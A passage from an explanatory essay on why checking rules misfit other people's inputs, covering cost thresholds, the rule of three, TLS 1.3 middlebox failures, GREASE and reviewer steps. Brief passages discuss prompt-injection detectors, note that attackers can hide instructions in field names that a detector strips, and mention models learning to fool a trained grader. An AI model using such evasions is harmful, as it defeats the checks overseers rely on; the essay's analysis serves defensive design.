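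| Problem | Author's inputs, now | Author's inputs, a year later | Outside inputs, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Change over time | Pass | Blocked | Pass |
| Misfit to other people's work | Pass | Pass | Blocked |

The baggage check of Reddy and colleagues was a plain error, since it was wrong on the tasks they used themselves. Salas found an error that produced missed blocks: in a separate version of the closing step, a revised answer from the model could skip the final check. Salas reports that the program wrongly closed two of three deceptive cases. That was a bug in the enforcement, whereas the completeness contract did what its text required.

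TFDV's list of dates from March 2019 is the simplest case of change over time, because it would have rejected the same team's data on 1 April. Shankar and colleagues describe several others. Fixed upper and lower limits on a feature become outdated, and shopping days such as Black Friday temporarily increase users' activity, which sets off checks that don't allow for it. Meta's false alarms probably had more to do with change over time, and with completeness being a poor guide to a model's performance, than with any other team's conventions, so they are weak evidence that rules fit their authors.

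However, change over time can also leave a team with rules that no longer fit it. Shankar and colleagues mention that, because of staff turnover, engineers at Meta often maintained features they hadn't created. When the person who wrote a check leaves, nobody on the team knows which oddities in the data are harmless, even if the data stays the same.

Salas's contract, the coding tests, the detectors and the transferred policies fit the misfit row best. Arkansas fits none of the rows neatly, because the officials had no inputs of their own on which the rule had worked. The drug alert is also hard to place, because its authors belonged to the same institution as the doctors, and the missing exception would probably have affected one of the authors' own patients.

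### Were the rules just badly written or too strict?

A sceptic could argue that the rules failed for simpler reasons. The people who wrote them may have been careless or set the standard too high, and a competent person could have fixed either fault without considering whose work the rule would apply to.

Each of the two policies that Zhang and colleagues built let the agent finish far more tasks on its own benchmark than the other policy did. Strictness alone can't explain this, because a rule that is merely too strict should refuse more good work than a looser one on both benchmarks. A difference in skill can't explain it either, because the same team built both policies in the same way. This is the cleanest evidence for misfit in any of the cases, although it comes from one pair of benchmarks and one agent model.

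The detectors show a similar reversal. After extra training, DeBERTa did far better on the project's own harmless texts than on the outside ones, while ProtectAI v2 did far better on the outside ones. Loosening the threshold also lets too many attacks through. Shire and Kim found that when DistilBERT's false blocks on harmless security texts were cut to 5%, it caught no more than 79% of attacks, even with a threshold chosen using the correct answers.

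Format also affects what a detector blocks. Shire and Kim took 333 of the harmless security texts and wrapped each one in JSON, surrounded it with other text, or put an official-looking instruction in front. DeBERTa blocked 81% of the altered texts, compared with 38% of the full harmless set. The added instruction may have made some texts more suspicious, so part of the rise could be justified. But excessive caution about security topics would not by itself explain such a large effect from changing the format.

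Carelessness is harder to rule out, partly because "badly written" can mean almost anything. If it means written without care, it doesn't describe the transferred policies, because their drafting instructions required rules that could be reused across tasks and banned exceptions for individual test cases. A solver checked the drafts, and people reviewed them. It doesn't describe the maintainers' software tests either, which protected a program from accidental changes as intended.

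The sceptic is at least half right about other cases. Monthly reports through a website were a poor design for Arkansas, and officials could have known this without a survey. Much of the over-blocking by Fable 5's first biology filter came from a crude rule that Anthropic had chosen for speed and later refined. Jharkhand's check can't have been simply too strict, because it also failed to reduce theft. Schauer's distinction fits it better, because the rule covered too much and too little at once, and making it stricter or looser would have made one of those errors worse.

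The failure of Salas's contract looks like misfit, but one foolish requirement that its author's own files happened to meet would produce the same result, so the cause remains undecided.

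## What loosening a rule costs, and how to test and repair one

Loosening a rule usually lets through more good inputs and more bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common bad inputs are.

### When blocking costs less than passing

The cost threshold given earlier comes from comparing two expected costs. With *F* for the cost of a false block, *M* for the cost of a missed one and *p* for the probability that an input is bad, blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average and passing costs *p* × *M*. Blocking is cheaper when:

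*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

An accounts office can hold a bank transfer until someone phones the supplier to check it. If a needless call costs £20 and a fraudulent transfer costs £20,000, the office should hold any transfer with more than a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent. Even if 99 of every 100 held transfers were genuine, the calls would cost less than the fraud they prevented. The office also checks expense claims. If wrongly returning a claim wastes £20 of an employee's time and paying an unjustified one costs £30, the office should return a claim only when the chance that it is unjustified exceeds 40%, so it should pay a claim with a 30% chance.

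*F* has to include the costs to the person refused, which are easy to leave out because they don't appear in the office's accounts.

The formula needs a probability, but most rules give only a verdict or a score. For a verdict, the probability is the rule's precision, which depends on the base rate, π. Suppose the two errors are equally harmful, so the office should block an input when it is more than 50% likely to be bad. The rule in the first section's base-rate table has a precision of 84% when one input in ten is bad, so the office should block what it flags. When one input in 100 is bad, the precision is only 32%, so the office should let flagged inputs through, even though the rule and the harm from each error are the same.

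A detector that gives scores has the same problem. If blocking a harmless text is as bad as missing an attack, a developer should block a text only if its score is at least (1 − π) / π times as common among attacks as among harmless texts, where π is the share of texts that are attacks. The required ratio is 1 when half the texts are attacks and 99 when one in 100 is. A threshold chosen on a test set that is half attacks will therefore be much too strict for a service where attacks are rare.

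### Moving the threshold or improving the rule

The ten-digit customer number shows the difference between loosening a rule and improving it. Suppose 1,000 customers fill in the form and 900 give the right number, 270 of them with a space. Of the other 100, who type no spaces, 30 leave out a digit, 30 add one and 40 swap two neighbouring digits.

| Rule | False blocks | Missed blocks |
|---|---|---|
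| Exactly ten digits | 270 | 40 |
| Ten or eleven characters, digits or spaces | 0 | 70 |
| Remove spaces, then require ten digits | 0 | 40 |
| Remove spaces, require ten digits and test a check digit | 0 | 0 |

The second rule exchanges 270 false blocks for 30 more missed ones. The third removes the false blocks without missing anything new. The fourth also uses new information, a final digit calculated from the others so that swapping two neighbours makes the number invalid. (The company would have had to issue its numbers that way.)

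Statisticians evaluate a rule with an adjustable threshold by plotting the share of bad inputs it blocks against the share of good inputs it blocks at every setting. Changing the threshold only moves the rule along this curve. If no point on the curve is good enough, as with Shire and Kim's injection detectors, the developer has to change what the detector learns or what information it uses. Some strict checks, like Jharkhand's fingerprint check, are so bad at both blocking bad inputs and admitting good ones that there is little accuracy on either to trade for the other.

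### Designing a test

A test should use work from other teams or tools. People other than the rule's author should judge whether that work meets the rule's purpose, without seeing the rule or its results. The author may make the same mistake as the rule and judge a file incomplete because its heading is unfamiliar.

The test also needs good and bad cases, including some that distinguish a requirement from a convention, such as a supplier file that puts its privacy rules under an unusual heading.

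Each change to the rule needs to be tested on a fresh set of cases. Salas's normalisation repair, which failed, was never tested this way. One way to prepare is to collect several batches of outside cases at the start and set aside all but one for later tests.

A new rule can also run on real inputs and record its verdicts without blocking anything, as Anthropic's 2026 misuse filter did for a month. Since every input passes, the owner can see what happens to the ones the rule would have refused. Reviewers should judge these and a random sample of the rest, to look for any that the rule wrongly allowed. Bad inputs get through during the trial. Leaving an old rule in force reduces this harm, but then the owner learns nothing from the trial about the inputs that the old rule refuses.

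*Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, describes how the internet company Cloudflare moves from a trial to full use in stages. Before it changes how it opens encrypted connections to a customer's server, it makes test connections separate from the customer's live traffic. If they work, it applies the change to a small share of real connections and reverses it if the server requests more retries than usual. It also rescans every server daily, because a server that passed last month may have new software.

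### How many good cases are enough?

Suppose a rule passes every good case in a test. If its true false-block rate is *f* and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of good cases. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so:

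*f* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the rule of three, about 60 good inputs must pass without a false block to show with 95% confidence that a safety rule's false-block rate is below 5%. The exact number is 59, because a rule that wrongly blocks 5% of good inputs has a 5.1% chance of letting 58 through in a row and a 4.8% chance of letting 59 through.

| False-block rate to rule out | Good cases needed if none is blocked | Good cases needed if one is blocked |
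|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

(These are one-sided limits, so they are slightly less demanding than the two-sided intervals given earlier for Salas's files.)

Doctors use the same arithmetic for complications they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons that a series of operations without a death doesn't make the risk zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples above 30, and also recommends checking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Similarly, an office that has heard of no false blocks may never have checked its refusals.

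Testing for a very rare problem takes far more than 59 cases. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives one false positive for every 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are right, compared with all of them if it never gives a false positive. Testing 13,000 healthy people without a false positive couldn't rule out that error rate, because the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as three in 13,000.

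The upper limit is not a best estimate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations out of caution can backfire. An owner who used the 5% limit to calculate the harm from false blocks after 59 clean cases would probably overstate it and might drop a useful rule. Trying the whole range of plausible rates would be better.

Demanding 59 passes in a row can also fail a good rule. A rule that wrongly blocks only 1% of good inputs has about a 45% chance of blocking at least one of the 59. The owner could instead test 93 cases and allow one false block, but only if they decide this before seeing the results.

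The 59 cases also have to be close to independent. Fifty-nine files from one outside team may all use the same headings, so they are weak evidence of how the rule will handle the next team's files. The same calculation works for missed blocks if the bad inputs in the test are a fair sample of those that will arrive. It doesn't work against attackers, because they look for inputs that the sample left out.

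### How network equipment blocked TLS 1.3

The best-measured repair of a badly fitting rule comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Each connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a TLS version and encryption keys. Many companies and mobile networks place equipment called middleboxes between the two sides to inspect or filter traffic. Middleboxes have their own rules about what a handshake may look like.

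In 2017 browser makers began testing TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol. Engineers at Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome, found that 1.7% of handshakes with a TLS 1.3 server failed under the old version and 7.7% failed under the new one. The new handshakes were valid, so the extra failures were false blocks.

TLS 1.3 dropped a few parts of the handshake that had been there since the 1990s and no longer did anything, but some middleboxes treated them as essential. Sullivan, in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, explains that makers of network devices often test their products against the traffic they see. If part of a protocol is allowed to vary but never does, someone will write code that assumes it is fixed. Engineers call this ossification. It resembles the confusion of headings with contents in the supplier files, except that a published standard specified what could change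 in TLS.

The browser makers couldn't repair other companies' equipment, so they made the new handshake look like TLS 1.2 resuming an earlier session. They did this by putting back a session number, an empty compression field and a message called ChangeCipherSpec. According to ImperialViolet (2018), a blog by a Google engineer, the faulty equipment had by then delayed TLS 1.3 for over a year.

The disguise worked. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports a test in which 160,809 Firefox browsers tried all three handshakes, five times each and in random order. A browser counted as failing a handshake only if all five attempts failed, which filtered out most temporary network problems. Rescorla later corrected one count, which puts the failure rate for undisguised TLS 1.3 at 2.95%. *More compatibility measurement results* describes a second test, on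 37,430 users of Nightly, Firefox's experimental version.

| Test | TLS 1.2 failed | TLS 1.3 failed | Disguised TLS 1.3 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, early test | 1.7% | 7.7% | Not tested |
| Chrome, later test | 1.4% | Not reported | 1.2% |
| Firefox, beta users | 1.58% | 2.95% | 1.63% |
| Firefox, Nightly users | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The extra failures ranged from six percentage points in Chrome's early test to almost none among Nightly users. In an October 2017 message, Rescorla also reported that Facebook had found minimal extra failures, and noted that the companies used different methods and populations. How often the middleboxes wrongly block a valid handshake therefore depends heavily on whose networks a test covers.

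The disguise removed nearly all the extra false blocks, and Rescorla described the changes as annoying but superficial, with no effect on the cryptography. But TLS 1.3 now has to include parts that do nothing, and the faulty rules are still in the equipment.

### A workaround that attackers could use

An earlier repair had exposed browsers to attack. When browsers introduced TLS 1.2, some older servers disconnected instead of agreeing on a version they knew. Browsers then retried with older and older versions, ending with SSL 3.0 from the 1990s. A browser couldn't tell whether a faulty server or an attacker on the network had caused a connection to fail, so an attacker could cause failures until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0.

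This seemed harmless until October 2014, when Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that reveals information encrypted with SSL 3.0. Few connections normally used that version, but the retries let attackers force many others onto it. Browsers quickly dropped SSL 3.0. Firefox stopped the insecure retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after owners had fixed most of the faulty servers.

The retries helped users reach sites they otherwise couldn't have, but anyone who could cause a failure could also trigger the looser rule. An office that relaxes a check after several failed attempts faces the same danger, because a fraudster can fail on purpose.

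### Sending unknown values on purpose

*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to stop the problem from returning by exercising the parts of TLS that are meant to vary. The standard reserves some values that will never have a meaning. A browser picks from them at random and adds them to the options it offers a server. A correct server ignores them and chooses an option it knows, but a server with too narrow a rule fails at once, so its developer can find the mistake before the software spreads.

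If a browser rearranges the fake values for every connection, a faulty server may fail only sometimes, and an automatic retry can hide the problem. Benjamin suggests balancing variety against keeping the arrangement fixed for a while, for example for one browser release.

GREASE seems to help, but nobody has measured by how much. *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for Post-Quantum Compatibility* (Ahmad, 2025) credits it with easing the move to encryption that can withstand future quantum computers. About 0.34% of the servers Cloudflare scanned still failed when they received one of the new keys in the first message. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) cautions that GREASE exercises only a small part of what a real change would use, and that its value is unproven beyond some cases in TLS. Slides from a 2026 talk at the security conference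 Troopers still list ossification as a problem "despite GREASE".

An organisation could borrow the idea by regularly testing its own contract with files that are sound but have unusual headings or layouts. The tests would find only problems caused by variations somebody thought to include, but would find them before a new supplier's files exposed them.

### Should a rule accept more than it requires?

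Internet engineers have argued for decades about how tolerant software should be. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited the early internet standards, advised programmers to make software conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. He reasoned that people may interpret even an explicit specification differently. Under this advice, a form should accept a customer number that contains a space.

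In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that tolerating faulty input does harm over time. If most software accepts a mistake, programs that make it will spread, and every new program then has to accept it too. Their example is a group of servers that disconnected if the browser's first message ended with an empty item, which the standard allowed. These servers were so common that browser makers had to learn about the bug and avoid triggering it. Tolerance can also hide security flaws.

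They recommend that software refuse faulty input with a clear error message, so that the input's author finds the mistake early, and that engineers keep the specification up to date. They say a strict community stays strict because new software has to comply to work at all, while faults accumulate in a tolerant one.

The two positions are closer than they look. Thomson and Schinazi accept flexibility that the specification spells out, especially where ordinary people supply the input. If the specification for a form allows spaces, accepting them requires no guesswork about what the user meant. They also want strictness to follow the specification, so their argument doesn't defend the middleboxes, which rejected messages that the standard allowed. The disguise for TLS 1.3 is a better example of what worries them, because it accommodated faulty equipment instead of correcting it.

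Thomson and Schinazi's argument also depends on the sender being able to fix the problem. A programmer who gets a precise error can fix the code for everyone, but an Arkansan who can't use the reporting website can't repair it, and a model whose patch fails a hidden test may never learn which name the test required. Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that people can update, and some engineers doubted that it applies to all such software. For rules about people, Postel's advice is usually the better starting point, as long as the rule's owner writes down what is acceptable instead of leaving each clerk to guess.

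### Repairs to the rule itself

Converting inputs to a common format before checking them is the easiest repair. It works for spaces in customer numbers, and removing field names from tool outputs helped one of the detectors Liu tested. But a conversion can lose information that matters. The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April to some people and 4 March to others, and a program that picks one will sometimes be wrong. Attackers can also hide an instruction in a field name if the detector checks the text without field names but the AI agent reads the original.

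Another repair is to keep hard stops only for invariants, the properties that every good input must have. Thomson and Pauly recommend writing these down, along with examples of what may change. For a supplier's file, an invariant might be that the bank account belongs to the supplier, while the heading of the privacy policy may vary. The airline cancellation check with no wrong blocks worked this way.

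A precise rule can miss dangers if its list is incomplete, as happened in Zheng and colleagues' test, where a crude check caught some that the precise one missed. An owner who removes a crude rule should therefore look at what it was catching, including things it was never meant to catch.

### Asking for more before refusing

A rule can also have a third outcome between passing and blocking. In TLS 1.3, a server can respond to a client's key by requesting a different one. Cloudflare relied on this for years to introduce quantum-resistant keys. It opened connections with an older type of key, which over 95% of servers accept, and indicated that it also supported the new type. Servers that preferred the new type requested it, and old servers continued with the older key.

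Each request delayed the connection by another round trip. On the domains that Ahmad and colleagues studied, about 52% of connections needed one. After Cloudflare began testing in advance which key each server prefers, the share fell to 3.7%, which saved more than 150 milliseconds at the 90th percentile of connection times.

The third outcome can also fail. Ahmad reports that 0.32% of scanned servers handled the retry wrongly and rejected the second message, while only 0.02% consistently failed because the new key made the first message too long for one packet. Similarly, a letter asking a Medicaid enrollee for proof may go to an old address. Anyone who adds such a step has to test it as carefully as the original rule and decide what happens if no reply comes.

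Sometimes a rule can reject only the faulty part of an input and accept the rest. Routers use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which routes are available. Its standard once required a router to restart the whole session after an invalid update, but many operators treated the affected route as withdrawn instead. A later standard made this graded response official. An office could do the same by paying the undisputed part of a claim, although this is only safe if the faulty part doesn't cast doubt on the rest.

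### Appeals and local exceptions

Appeals are better for finding out why a rule fails than for counting how often. When Google turned on the disguised TLS 1.3 for most Chrome users, complaints led its engineers to buy a Canon printer and a Cisco security device and reproduce the faults. But Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, notes that only a tiny fraction of problems are reported. The people who complain may also differ from those who don't, as with the Arkansans who wrongly believed they had failed the work test. An appeals process that lets people succeed merely by persisting also rewards persistent fraud.

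A local exception lets one site depart from the general rule. When Chrome introduced quantum-resistant keys, its developers first ran them on 10% of ordinary users for several months. *Intent to Ship* describes a setting that then let a company's administrator switch the keys off until the makers of its network equipment caught up. This kept offices online, but their connections lacked the new protection while the keys were off.

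Exceptions can be hard to remove. Thomson and Pauly recount how some servers for DNS, the internet's address book, couldn't handle a new extension. Other software learned to retry without it, and the workaround lasted until the industry agreed to remove it on a single day in 2019. Removing it took an enormous effort and cut most users off from a small number of sites. If each exception had an expiry date, someone would at least have to renew it deliberately. Exceptions also cover only the cases people foresaw when writing them. The Philadelphia drug alert had this problem because its phone override applied to only one of the two drugs.

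### A second judgement on blocked inputs

A person or an AI model can review what the rule blocks. Huang and colleagues' two-step grader for mathematics worked this way and gave better training results than fixed rules alone.

The effect on both errors is easy to calculate. Take the rule that catches 95% of bad inputs and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones, with 10 bad inputs in every 1,000. Suppose a reviewer upholds 90% of the correct blocks and 20% of the false ones:

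| Per 1,000 inputs | Rule alone | Rule and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good inputs blocked | 19.8 | 4.0 |
| Bad inputs passed | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Precision | 32% | 68% |

For every 1,000 inputs, the reviewer reads only about 29 and prevents 15.8 false blocks, but lets through almost one more bad input. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, this is worth it if a missed block costs less than about 17 times as much as a false one. It is clearly worth it for the expense claims, but the office should keep making the calls for the bank transfers, where a missed block costs 1,000 times as much as a false one.

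Real reviewers may do worse than this one if they decide by habit, as hospital staff often seem to do with drug alerts. A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but people or other models can learn what fools it, as happened with Huang and colleagues' trained grader. The owner should mix some known good and bad cases into the reviewer's work and measure both kinds of error in the reviewer's decisions too.
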